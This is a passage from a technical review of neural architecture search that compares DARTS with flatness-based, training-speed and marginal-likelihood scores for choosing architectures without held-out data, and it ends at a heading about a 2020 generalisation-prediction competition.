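Each operation o has an architecture parameter α_o that determines its share p_o of the mixture. These parameters are continuous, so DARTS can adjust them by gradient descent. It alternates between updating the weights to reduce the training loss and updating the architecture parameters to reduce the validation loss. At the end, it keeps only the operations with the largest shares.

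This last step can change the network considerably. If three operations have parameters of 1, 0 and 0, their shares are 58%, 21% and 21%. The final architecture uses only the first operation, so its share rises from 58% to 100%.

### Stopping when the curvature rises

DARTS sometimes chooses very bad architectures. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, ran it on four reduced versions of its usual search space. In three of them, it filled the cells mostly with skip connections. In the fourth, it gave five of a cell's eight connections an operation that outputs pure noise. They also ran it on a space of only 81 architectures, all of which they had already evaluated. DARTS found one close to the best, but from about epoch 40 its choices got worse, even though the supernet's validation error didn't rise.

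Zela and colleagues suspected that DARTS was settling in sharp minima of the validation loss. They computed the Hessian of this loss with respect to the architecture parameters, not the weights, and used its largest eigenvalue to measure curvature. The matrix is small because the usual DARTS space has only 224 architecture parameters (14 connections × eight operations × two cell types). When the curvature is high, deleting all but the strongest operations can raise the loss sharply. In their experiments, low curvature never led to a large drop in accuracy at this step.

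For 24 architectures found in one of the reduced spaces, the top eigenvalue had a Pearson correlation (a measure of linear association) of 0.867 with test error on CIFAR-10. The architectures came from DARTS runs with different amounts of regularisation, which discourages overfitting. Regularisation may have affected both the curvature and the test error, so the correlation doesn't show that curvature alone would identify good architectures.

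Their stopping rule smooths the eigenvalue λ over five epochs and ends the search at epoch i if

λ(i − 5) / λ(i) < 0.75

The search then returns the architecture from epoch i − 5. For example, a rise from 0.30 to 0.42 over five epochs gives a ratio of 0.71 and stops the search.

The early-stopping rule reduced the average test error in all 12 combinations of the four search spaces with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10 the reductions ranged from 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points, and in one SVHN case the error fell from 9.9% to 2.8%. But the rule mostly fixed a method that was failing. When Zela and colleagues ran each method four times and kept the best result on validation data, random search in a supernet still beat early-stopped DARTS in three of the 12 cases. In one of these, on CIFAR-100, random search had an error of 23.3% and early-stopped DARTS had 28.4%.

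RobustDARTS, the method they finally recommended, runs DARTS four times with different amounts of regularisation, retrains the four resulting architectures for a limited time and picks the one with the best validation performance. The choice therefore depends on held-out accuracy measured outside the supernet, and doesn't use the eigenvalue, the curvature measure that was supposed to guide it.

### Good architectures with high curvature

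The rise in curvature is easy to reproduce. *μDARTS* (2021) also reports that the top eigenvalue keeps growing during an ordinary DARTS search. It is more doubtful that a search needs to avoid this growth.

Chu and Zhang (2020), in *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search*, added random noise to the input of skip connections during the search so that DARTS would rely on them less. They found good architectures at high eigenvalues, with an average accuracy of 97.35% on CIFAR-10 in the full DARTS space. In the four reduced spaces, their average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at least matched that of early stopping, with the largest difference on CIFAR-100 (77.9% against 71.1%). Chu and Zhang argue that curvature at a single point is weak evidence about the wider neighbourhood, and that their noise smooths the loss across that neighbourhood. Their results are therefore stronger evidence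 against using the eigenvalue as a search criterion than against using flatness in general.

*DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) offers another explanation, which doesn't involve flatness: the search may select skip connections because they make the supernet easier to train, whether or not they help the final network. The method adds a separate skip connection between every two nodes and gradually fades it out, so that the candidate skip connections would lose this advantage. Its average test error in the full DARTS space was 2.63% on CIFAR-10 and 17.51% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.95% and 18.01% for RobustDARTS. If the explanation is right, high curvature is a symptom of the problem, and a search that stops whenever it appears may reject good architectures.

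### Scoring an architecture by its neighbours

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Neighborhood-Aware Neural Architecture Search*, measured flatness by actually editing the architecture. The neighbourhood N(a) of an architecture a contains a itself and every architecture that differs from it in at most d operations. Their main score is

score(a) = average validation error of the architectures in N(a)

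On NAS-Bench-201 they used d = 1. Each cell has six connections with four alternative operations for each, so a neighbourhood contains 6 × 4 + 1 = 25 architectures. An architecture's own validation error makes up only 4% of its score.

To test the score, they repeatedly drew 100 random architectures and ranked them using validation errors on CIFAR-10 after 90 epochs, less than half of full training. They compared each ranking with the final test errors on three datasets.

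| Score | Tau, CIFAR-10 | Tau, CIFAR-100 | Tau, ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture's own validation error | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Average over its neighbourhood | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

On CIFAR-10, the share of pairs of architectures ranked in the right order rose from 83% to 88%. Some of this gain may come from averaging rather than flatness. Validation error partway through training is a noisy estimate of final performance, and averaging it over 25 similar networks reduces the noise.

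Wang and colleagues also tried adding the standard deviation of the neighbours' errors to the architecture's own error. This score measures flatness more directly, and its tau on CIFAR-100 was 0.73. Flatness therefore seems to help, but averaging the neighbours' performance helped more. Using the worst error in the neighbourhood gave a tau of 0.64, slightly below the baseline.

Their most careful test compared architectures with similar validation errors. They took the 100 architectures with the lowest validation error on CIFAR-10 and split them into a flat half and a sharp half, by how much the validation errors of each architecture's neighbours varied. They repeated this with validation errors from four points in training.

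| Epoch of validation | Validation error, flat / sharp | Final test error, CIFAR-10 | Final test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18.39% / 18.45% | 6.33% / 6.67% | 29.15% / 30.10% |
| 60 | 16.15% / 16.43% | 6.28% / 6.91% | 29.15% / 30.56% |
| 90 | 14.55% / 14.57% | 6.23% / 6.66% | 28.90% / 30.00% |
| 120 | 12.67% / 12.81% | 6.13% / 6.33% | 28.59% / 29.28% |

The flat architectures did better every time, so flatness provided information that the validation error did not. The advantage was smallest at epoch 120, the latest point compared. Flatness may mainly compensate for stopping training early, in which case it would add less information beyond validation accuracy when networks are fully trained.

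A neighbourhood score also takes a lot of computation, because it requires results for many networks. Wang and colleagues therefore compared two random searches that each used 1,000 trained networks. The ordinary search considered 1,000 candidates, and the neighbourhood search considered 100, with ten networks for each. Scoring candidates by the median of their neighbours' errors reduced the test error from 6.39% to 6.20% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.81% to 28.33% on CIFAR-100. Using the mean instead gave no improvement on CIFAR-10, at 6.39%, but still reduced the error on CIFAR-100, to 28.68%.

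### Flat regions in DARTS

Wang and colleagues also applied their idea to DARTS. At each step, their version averaged the validation loss over the current mixture and nine altered versions of it. The alterations were not very small, since they could affect six of a cell's 14 connections. In the full DARTS space, the test error fell only from 2.70% to 2.63% on CIFAR-10, but from 17.72% to 16.48% on CIFAR-100. In one of the reduced spaces where DARTS fails, it fell from 4.13% to 2.97% on CIFAR-10.

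A more recent method replaces the sampled neighbours with a single step in a bad direction. Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2025), in *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)*, adapted sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for flat minima in weight space. Before each update, A²M moves the architecture parameters a little way towards higher validation loss:

α̃ = α + ρ × (gradient of the validation loss at α)

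The method computes the gradient at α̃, adds a correction for curvature and uses the result to update the original α. If the loss rises steeply nearby, the gradient at α̃ reflects this and pushes the search elsewhere. The extra calculations made the searches take 1.1 to 1.3 times as long.

Gambella and colleagues added A²M to seven versions of DARTS in two search spaces and reported an average gain of 3.6 percentage points in test accuracy on CIFAR-10. About four fifths of that gain came from two baselines that had failed on NAS-Bench-201. Ordinary DARTS rose from 72.9% to 92.4%, and the PC-DARTS variant rose from 70.9% to 92.0%. Two other versions chose the same architectures with and without A²M. In the larger DARTS space, where none of the baselines had failed, the gains on CIFAR-10 were between 0.05 and 0.20 points.

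The choice of ρ may also have inflated the results. Gambella and colleagues say they chose ρ by validation performance, but the comparison in their appendix reports test accuracy, and they used the values with the highest test accuracy. On NAS-Bench-201, the outcome depended heavily on the random starting point when ρ was too small or too large.

Their measurements of the NAS-Bench-201 landscape support the idea that good architectures lie near other good ones. They compared paths between pairs of similarly accurate architectures that differed in three operations. The barrier, or drop in accuracy along the path, was 0.24 points between two architectures with about 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 54 points between two with about 75%. However, measuring the barrier requires the accuracy of the architectures along the path, which a search without held-out data doesn't have.

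### Adding noise to a supernet's weights

Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GeNAS*, measured flatness in weight space for candidates inside a trained supernet. They gave each candidate its share of the supernet's weights, added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise and recorded the validation loss. With three noise levels σ₁ < σ₂ < σ₃, the score is

1 / ( |L(σ₂) − L(σ₁)|/(σ₂ − σ₁) + |L(σ₃) − L(σ₂)|/(σ₃ − σ₂) + b × L(σ₁)/σ₁ )

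where L(σ) is the validation loss after adding noise with standard deviation σ. The first two terms measure how steeply the loss rises. The third is close to the ordinary validation loss, because σ₁ is very small, and b sets its weight. A higher score is better.

On NAS-Bench-201, the best noise levels were 0.002, 0.01 and 0.02. If the losses at these levels are 1.00, 1.04 and 1.20, the two flatness terms are 0.04/0.008 = 5 and 0.16/0.01 = 16, and the third term, which comes from the validation loss, is 500b. With the default b = 1, the third term makes up 96% of the total in this example, even though the researchers describe the whole score as a measure of flatness.

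They tested different values of b by comparing the scores with final test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Weight b of the validation loss | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| 0 (flatness only) | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.58 |

Flatness alone ordered about 59% of pairs of architectures correctly, not much better than guessing. One reason was that the least accurate architectures had the flattest minima. Their loss was high, and noise hardly changed it. At b = 16, where validation loss dominates, the score ordered 79% of pairs correctly. The best mixture ordered 80% correctly, so on this benchmark adding flatness to validation loss gained about one percentage point.

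The result also depended on the amount of noise. Raising the upper two levels to 0.02 and 0.04 reduced tau from 0.60 to 0.54 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.58 to 0.24 on ImageNet-16-120. Someone without trained architectures to compare would struggle to choose the right levels.

The score did better in the larger DARTS space. Jeong, Yu and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10, then trained the chosen architectures on ImageNet. Those chosen by the GeNAS score reached 75.95% accuracy, compared with 75.32% for those chosen by validation accuracy. When they searched on CIFAR-100 instead, the figures were 76.05% and 75.37%. The architectures were similar in size, so parameter count probably explains little of the difference. But the score again included the validation loss, so these comparisons don't show how flatness alone would have done.

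### Measuring flatness on training data

FlatNAS is the only one of these search methods that measures flatness on training data. Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2024), in *FlatNAS*, added noise to a candidate's weights and measured the rise in its training error:

R = average training error with noise − training error without noise

They scaled the noise to each weight, as in magnitude-aware sharpness, with a standard deviation of 5% of the weight's size, and averaged over 20 random draws. R is lower for flatter networks.

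FlatNAS combines R with the validation error:

score = v × validation error + γ(1 − v) × R

The weight v is between 0 and 1, and γ puts the two quantities on a similar scale. The search minimises both the score and the number of parameters. It starts with 100 architectures from a supernet and adds eight more in each of 30 rounds, training each one with SAM. A separate model learns to predict the scores of untrained architectures, and its predictions help choose which ones to try next.

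Gambella and colleagues mainly wanted to find networks that work well on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. For comparison, they used CNAS, a similar search that uses validation accuracy but not flatness. They trained the CNAS architecture both in the ordinary way and with SAM. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Error on clean images | R, in percentage points | Average error on corrupted images |
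|---|---|---|---|
| FlatNAS, v = 0.1 (mostly flatness) | 9.81% | 7.85 | 35.26% |
| FlatNAS, v = 0.5 | 9.34% | 2.11 | 26.58% |
| FlatNAS, v = 0.9 (mostly validation error) | 8.62% | 6.18 | 30.19% |
| CNAS, trained with SAM | 8.60% | 2.18 | 31.48% |
| CNAS, ordinary training | 9.61% | 17.51 | 34.58% |

The last two rows have the same architecture, yet SAM reduced R from 17.51 to 2.18. Nearly all the improvement in flatness could therefore come from the training method. The fairest comparison is between FlatNAS and CNAS trained with SAM. With equal weights, FlatNAS had a much lower error on corrupted images but a higher error on clean ones, and its R was almost the same. On CIFAR-100, its error was lower on both clean images (27.7% against 29.1%) and corrupted ones (48.7% against 50.8%).

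Giving flatness most of the weight increased the errors on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it also didn't produce the flattest network, since R was 7.85 at v = 0.1 and 2.11 at v = 0.5. The search may have been too noisy, or too dependent on its predictions, to minimise R reliably.

FlatNAS used validation error even at v = 0.1, and the other methods calculate flatness from validation results, so none of them shows that a score from the training set can replace held-out data. The evidence does support using flatness to supplement validation accuracy, especially when that accuracy comes from a supernet or from partly trained networks. To justify dropping the validation set, researchers would have to train the candidates on all the available data, choose one by its training error and flatness, and compare its test error with that of an architecture chosen by validation accuracy and then retrained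 on all the data. They would also need to check that the chosen architecture beats the largest network.

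## Training speed and marginal likelihood

Ru and colleagues predict a network's final test accuracy by adding up the losses that training already produces for each batch of examples, and they favour the architecture with the smallest total.

Bayesian statistics offers a possible reason why training speed can help select architectures. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the training data, averaged over its prior distribution of weights. Statisticians have long used it to choose between models without held-out data, and its negative logarithm is a sum of losses recorded as the model learns.

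### Summing the training losses

Let L_t be the average loss over all the batches in epoch t. After T epochs, the training speed estimate is

TSE = L_1 + L_2 + … + L_T

This is the area under the training curve. Training is often unstable in the first few epochs, so Ru and colleagues also tried two variants that reduce their influence:

TSE-E = the sum of L_t over the last E epochs only

TSE-EMA = Σ γ^(T−t) × L_t, with γ slightly below 1

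Suppose two networks have the following training losses.

| Network | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | TSE | TSE-E (E = 1) | TSE-EMA (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 3.25 |
| B | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 0.4 | 5.08 |

Both curves end at 0.4, but A fell sooner, so its sum is much smaller. TSE and TSE-EMA therefore pick A, while TSE-E with E = 1 gives a tie.

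Ru and colleagues tried values of E from a tenth of an epoch to 70 epochs, and E = 1 gave the best rankings in every case. That variant is the average training loss over the latest epoch. It measures how well a network currently fits the data, not how quickly it got there, so its success is weak evidence for training speed itself. For TSE-EMA they chose γ = 0.999. With this value, a loss from ten epochs ago still has 99% of its original weight, so the score is close to the plain sum.

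They also showed that the loss on a single batch ranks architectures less well than the sum of the losses over an epoch, and took this as support for the theory of training speed. A simpler explanation is that summing over hundreds of batches averages out noise.

### Results on NAS benchmarks

The main comparison covered 6,466 distinct architectures from NAS-Bench-201, 5,000 from the DARTS space, 50,000 versions of ResNet and ResNeXt, and 552 randomly wired networks trained to recognise flowers. Ru and colleagues measured Spearman's rho between each early estimate and the final test accuracy. With at most half of the full training time, TSE-E and TSE-EMA ranked the architectures better than early validation accuracy did in every space. They remained competitive among the top 1% of the ResNet and ResNeXt networks, although no method's correlation in that group was much above 0.6.

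A random generator produced the randomly wired networks, eight for each of 69 settings. After 10 of 250 epochs, the average TSE-EMA for each setting correlated with the average final accuracy (rho = 0.851) and identified the best setting. Early validation accuracy had a lower correlation at every training length tested.

In searches on NAS-Bench-201, training each candidate for 10 epochs instead of 200 cut the training compute per candidate by 95%. Given 50 hours on CIFAR-100, an evolutionary search guided by TSE-EMA found an architecture with a test error of about 26%. Random search guided by TSE-EMA reached about 26.8%, only slightly better than random search guided by validation accuracy after 10 epochs.

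One reason training losses can predict test accuracy better than validation results do is that validation loss can rise while validation accuracy improves. This happens because a network that becomes more confident incurs a larger loss on each remaining mistake. Ru and colleagues describe three architectures with validation accuracies of 70%, 67% and 64% on CIFAR-100. Their final training losses of 0.05, 0.31 and 0.69 rank them correctly, but the least accurate network had the lowest validation loss.

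This doesn't explain the score's advantage over validation accuracy. On NAS-Bench-201, that advantage lasted until about epoch 150 of 200. After that, many networks had training losses near zero on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the score could no longer distinguish them. Ru and colleagues suggest fully training about ten architectures, finding the earliest epoch at which any of their training losses falls below 0.1, and using the score only up to 90% of that point.

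The sum also works inside a supernet. In this test, each candidate architecture took its weights from the supernet and trained for 100 more batches. The table gives Spearman's rho with the accuracy these architectures reach when trained separately on CIFAR-10. RandNAS, FairNAS and MultiPaths are ways of training a supernet.

| Supernet and search space | Sum of training losses | Sum of validation losses | Validation accuracy |
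|---|---|---|---|
| RandNAS, NAS-Bench-201 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| FairNAS, NAS-Bench-201 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| MultiPaths, NAS-Bench-201 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| RandNAS, DARTS space | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The training sum had the highest or joint-highest correlation in every row. But with the two more advanced supernets, summing validation losses worked just as well, so the gain there came from summing losses, not from using training data. In the DARTS space, the ten architectures with the best training sums averaged 93.64% accuracy, compared with 93.20% for the ten with the best validation accuracy.

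All these experiments train every candidate for the same number of epochs with the same settings. Under these conditions, a poor architecture often can't fit the data, so it has a high training loss and also does badly on the test set. Training accuracy alone is a good predictor of test accuracy on NAS-Bench-201. On ImageNet-16-120, no architecture had a training loss below 0.1 even after 200 epochs. Much of the score's success may therefore come from detecting underfitting.

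### Slow training and small gaps

Jiang and colleagues found the opposite relationship overall. They counted the weight updates each network needed to reach a training loss of 0.1. Across all networks, Kendall's tau between this count and the generalisation gap was −0.264, so the slower network had the smaller gap in about 63% of pairs. But when only depth varied, the average tau was 0.440, and the faster network had the smaller gap in about 72% of pairs.

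Ru and colleagues cite these step counts as evidence that training speed predicts generalisation. The counts do predict it, but in the pooled data, picking the fastest network would have tended to mean picking the wrong one.

Jiang and colleagues predicted the generalisation gap, while Ru and colleagues predicted test accuracy. This difference can't explain much of the conflict between their results, because Jiang and colleagues trained all their networks to the same low loss, so ranking by gap was almost the same as ranking by test error.

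Their stopping rule matters more because it removes underfitting, and underfitting may account for much of the correlation in the benchmark results. A sum of losses should therefore predict generalisation less well among networks that all fit their data equally well. But the same rule applied to both the depth comparisons and the pooled comparison, so it can't explain why their correlations have opposite signs.

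Changes to training settings can produce networks that train more slowly but generalise better. In Jiang and colleagues' controlled comparisons, tau was −0.861 when only dropout varied, −0.664 for batch size and −0.628 for weight decay. Dropout and weight decay make the training data harder to fit and usually reduce overfitting. The batch size result partly reflects measuring speed in updates. An epoch has four times as many updates with batches of 32 as with batches of 128, so a network trained with smaller batches can need more updates but fewer epochs.

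Architecture searches normally fix these settings, which removes the main source of the conflict. A search space that allowed different amounts of dropout would bring the conflict back, because the sum of losses would favour candidates with too little dropout. Ru and colleagues say that comparing networks with different training settings is outside the scope of their work.

The remaining evidence gives only modest support for choosing architectures by training speed. For width, the average tau was just 0.043. In the same study, the rule of thumb that favours deeper and wider networks did better on both depth and width, and it requires no training.

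### Marginal likelihood as a sum of predictions

A Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution p(w) over its weights. For an architecture M and training data D, the marginal likelihood is

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw

The marginal likelihood rewards a model for fitting the data but penalises unnecessary flexibility. The probabilities a model assigns to all possible datasets must add up to 1, so a model that could have produced almost any dataset can't give a high probability to the one observed.

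By the chain rule of probability, the logarithm splits into one term for each example:

log p(D | M) = Σ log p(example i | examples 1 to i − 1, M)

Each term measures how well the model predicts an example after learning from the earlier ones, so its negative is the loss on an example the model has not yet seen. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes the marginal likelihood as a measure of training speed, where a fast model needs few examples to predict well.

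Here are two made-up models and the probabilities they assign to the correct labels of three examples.

| Model | Example 1 | Example 2, given 1 | Example 3, given 1 and 2 | Product of all three | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The marginal likelihood is the product of all three probabilities, so it favours A. (The last column matters for an objection discussed below.)

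Computing the exact prediction for each example means averaging over the posterior distribution of the weights given the earlier examples, which usually takes too much computation. Lyle and colleagues instead sample weights from this distribution and average the log probabilities they give the next example. The sum of these averages over all examples is, in expectation, a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The gap is the sum of the KL divergences between the distribution before each example and the distribution after it. Averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound.

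For linear regression with a Gaussian prior, gradient descent can produce these samples exactly:

1. Draw starting weights from the prior.
2. Train to convergence on the first i − 1 examples.
3. Record the loss on example i.
4. Repeat for every i and add up the losses.

The argument also holds for infinitely wide neural networks trained with a modified form of gradient descent, because these networks behave like linear models. In tests on linear models, the model with the highest estimated marginal likelihood also had the highest true marginal likelihood. In one test, only the first 15 of 30 input features carried information, and the best model used exactly those 15.

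For ordinary networks, the derivation holds only as an analogy. During the first epoch, each batch is new to the network, so its loss measures prediction, although the network has taken only one step on each earlier batch instead of training to convergence. From the second epoch onwards, the network has already trained on every batch, so the losses measure memory as well as prediction. TSE-E with E = 1, the variant that ranked best, normally uses only these later losses and leaves out the first epoch, which fits the theory best.

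Lyle and colleagues describe the extension to ordinary training as a conjecture. They suggest that the loss falls faster when an update on one batch also improves predictions on other batches, and that such updates should help on new data too. They found a strong correlation between summed training losses and test loss for a few small networks trained on pictures of clothing, but called the evidence preliminary. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) presents the area under the learning curve as a principled way to select models and names architecture search as one case of model selection.

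### The Laplace approximation

Another way to estimate the marginal likelihood is to train a network once and approximate the integral around its final weights w*. The Laplace approximation assumes that the plausible weights form a single Gaussian hump centred on w*. For a network with P weights, it gives

log p(D | M) ≈ log p(D | w*) + log p(w*) + (P/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

The first term measures how well the trained network fits the data, and the second measures how plausible its weights were under the prior. The last two terms measure the volume of the hump, where H is the Hessian of −log[p(D | w) p(w)] at w*. Higher curvature makes the hump narrower and lowers the score.

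The formula is easier to read when the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same precision δ (one over the variance) for every weight. Let h_i be the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the training loss, summed over the examples. The last three terms then combine into

−(δ/2) ‖w*‖² − ½ Σ log(1 + h_i/δ)

The score is therefore the fit minus a penalty for large weights and a penalty for curvature. Directions in which the loss is nearly flat add almost nothing to the penalty, so a large network doesn't necessarily have a large penalty. Like the soft rank, the penalty depends mainly on how many directions the data constrains.

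Computing H is impractical for a large network. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with approximations that use only first derivatives of the network and keep only the diagonal or a compact block for each layer. The method also tunes the prior during training by adjusting a separate δ for each layer every few epochs to increase the estimated marginal likelihood. After training, the user picks the architecture with the highest estimate.

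Immer and colleagues compared about 40 networks on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these were plain convolutional networks and ResNets with widths from 2 to 64 and depths from 1 to 110. Spearman's rho between the estimate and test accuracy was 0.97 on both. On FashionMNIST, where they compared convolutional with fully connected networks, it was 0.69. They say the correlation was lower there because the method tends to rank much smaller networks above slightly more accurate ones.

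A rho of 0.97 is very high for a score that uses only training data, but the networks varied widely in size, and one with two channels is easy to tell from one with 64. Wider ResNets had both higher estimates and higher accuracy, so counting channels would also have ranked many of the networks correctly. Depth showed no clear trend.

The method saves data, but training took about twice as long with the layer-by-layer approximation and an update every 10 epochs. Immer and colleagues also had to replace batch normalisation, which conflicts with a Gaussian prior on the weights, so the method doesn't apply directly to most networks in NAS benchmarks.

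All candidates also need to be scored with the same approximation. On CIFAR-10, a layer-by-layer approximation gave estimates per training example of −0.967 for a convolutional network and −0.717 for a ResNet, while a diagonal approximation gave −1.359 and −0.876. The ResNet scored higher with both, but switching to the diagonal approximation lowered the convolutional network's estimate by 0.39, more than the 0.25 gap between the two architectures under the layer-by-layer approximation.

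### Objections to the marginal likelihood

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data was before the model learned anything, whereas the user wants to know how well the model predicts afterwards. In the example with three labels, model B predicts better from the second example onwards, but its bad first guess leaves its marginal likelihood at half of A's.

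B also learns faster, in that it needs only one example to predict well. This contradicts the claim that faster-learning models always have a higher marginal likelihood. The claim holds only if the models' initial predictions are equally good. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) repeats this criticism and applies it to Ru and colleagues' training speed estimate. The criticism undermines the theory behind the estimate, but not its measured correlations.

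Lotfi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with curves made of sines and cosines. They generated 100 points from a curve with nine frequencies and compared a model that allowed all nine with one that allowed only three. The larger model fitted the true curve much better, yet its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller one. The larger model predicted better after more than 50 points, but its poor early predictions kept its marginal likelihood lower until nearly 300 points. Giving the larger model a more suitable prior solved the problem.

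They then repeated the architecture comparison of Immer and colleagues with 25 convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but fixed the prior precision instead of tuning it. On CIFAR-100, the Laplace estimate correlated positively with test accuracy at a precision of 100. The correlation became increasingly negative as they lowered the precision to 0.1 and 0.001, although the test accuracies hardly changed.

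A direction with h = 1 adds ½ log(1.01), or about 0.005, to the curvature penalty when the precision δ is 100, but ½ log(1001), or about 3.5, when δ is 0.001. For a network with 1,000 such directions, the total penalty is about 5 in the first case and 3,450 in the second. At low precision, the penalty can therefore outweigh differences in fit and favour small networks.

Tuning the prior restored a positive correlation, as Immer and colleagues had found, but only with enough settings to tune. Among the plain convolutional networks, the correlation was still negative with a single precision for the whole network, but positive with a separate precision for each layer. Lotfi and colleagues object that there is no theory for how many settings to tune, and that with too many the marginal likelihood can overfit. The 0.97 is therefore a result for one particular procedure, and a user without held-out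 data couldn't easily tell whether a different version had failed.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* notes that a high marginal likelihood implies a PAC-Bayes guarantee on new data, which is an argument for using it to select models. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the guarantee applies to a model chosen in advance, and that it is too loose to be informative when the marginal likelihood is poor. Comparing k models adds log k to the complexity term of the bound. This adds little for an architecture search, since log k is only about 9.7 for all 15,625 cells in NAS-Bench-201. Tuning the prior continuously is a more serious problem because it amounts to comparing infinitely many models. Immer and colleagues tuned up to about 400 continuous prior settings for one ResNet.

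### Conditional marginal likelihood and hidden validation

Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving out the early predictions:

conditional log marginal likelihood = Σ log p(example i | examples 1 to i − 1, M), for i from m to n

The model learns from the first m − 1 examples, and only its predictions for the rest count. In the three-label example, dropping the first label gives 0.72 for A and 0.90 for B, so the choice switches to B. In the architecture comparison, this version correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low prior precision. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were accurate but overconfident. Correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

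Lotfi and colleagues trained each network on 80% of the training data and used another 5% to adjust the spread of the Laplace approximation. They calculated the score from predictions on the remaining 15%, averaged over 20 sampled sets of weights. The network never trained on that 15%, so it is effectively validation data. The score therefore lacks the main advantage of the ordinary marginal likelihood, which allows every example to be used for training.

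Lotfi and colleagues don't regard the similarity to cross-validation as a defect, and point out that the marginal likelihood is arguably a form of cross-validation too. Fong and Holmes (2019) made this precise in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*. They proved that the log marginal likelihood is equivalent to the score a model gets for predicting p held-out examples, averaged over every possible held-out set and every value of p. The average includes cases where the model must predict nearly everything from its prior, which is why the prior matters so much. Fong and Holmes also suggest scoring predictions only after a preparatory training phase.

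Despite this equivalence, the two scores can differ in practice. The Laplace estimate comes from one network trained on all the data, while the conditional version requires a network that was not trained on the scored examples.

The conditional score differs from an ordinary validation loss in one respect, in that it evaluates the held-out examples jointly. Suppose one sampled set of weights gives the correct labels of two examples probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging over the two sets first gives each example a probability of 0.5, and the product is 0.25. The joint probability is the average of the two sets' products, which is 0.09. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, likewise notes that maximising likelihood is ambiguous when there are several data points.

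The distinction seems to have made little difference for choosing architectures. The conditional score predicted test accuracy better than the validation loss of a single trained network, but the validation loss averaged over sampled weights did about as well. Someone willing to hold out 20% of the data could therefore use an ordinary validation measure. The conditional score is more clearly useful for tuning many continuous settings by gradient descent, where Lotfi and colleagues got better results with it than with the full marginal likelihood on small datasets. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, a post on the ICLR blog track, questions how applicable and effective the conditional score is in deep learning.

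### A bound based on functions

In 2020, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis used the marginal likelihood in a PAC-Bayes bound that avoids measuring distances between weights. Many different weights can make a network compute the same function, and they place the prior on the functions. Let P(S) be the probability that a network with random starting weights already classifies all m training examples correctly. If a learner picks at random from the functions that do so, in proportion to their prior probability, its test error ε satisfies

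−log(1 − ε) < [ log(1/P(S)) + log m + log(1/δ) + log(1/γ) ] / (m − 1)

δ and γ are the small probabilities that the bound fails because of an unlucky training set or an unlucky choice of function. P(S) is the marginal likelihood of making no mistakes on the training set. If log(1/P(S)) is 1,500 for 10,000 examples, and δ and γ are both 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.152 and the error is below roughly 14%. This bound is far more informative than the weight-based bounds.

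A probability as small as e^(−1500) can't be estimated by sampling random networks, so Valle-Pérez and Louis approximated the network by a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a randomly initialised network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. They estimated how strongly the outputs for different images vary together across random networks, and used this to calculate P(S). In their experiments, the bound tracked differences in test error between architectures, as well as the effects of the dataset and the number of training examples, but it did not capture differences between optimisers.

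Zhang and Louis tested the bound again in 2025. It ranked their three datasets correctly and tracked the fall in error as the training set grew. It also can't have the kind of fragility they found in the path norm, because its calculation uses nothing from the trained network.

This stability is a drawback for architecture search. Real networks develop new internal features during training, such as detectors for particular shapes, and some architectures may do this better than others. The Gaussian process keeps the features of a random network, so two architectures that start out alike receive the same bound even if one learns much better features. The approximation also treats every layer as infinitely wide, so it is poorly suited to choosing widths. It is better suited to comparing layer types and connection patterns, whose differences are already present in the untrained network. Even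 then, the time for exact Gaussian process calculations grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so a search over thousands of candidates would have to use a small part of the training set.

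## Scores from altered or synthetic training examples

Researchers can also replace held-out examples with new ones made from the training set. They might blend two training photos of cats, for example, and check whether the network still classifies the result as a cat. Entries using scores of this kind took the top places in Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference.

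### The competition

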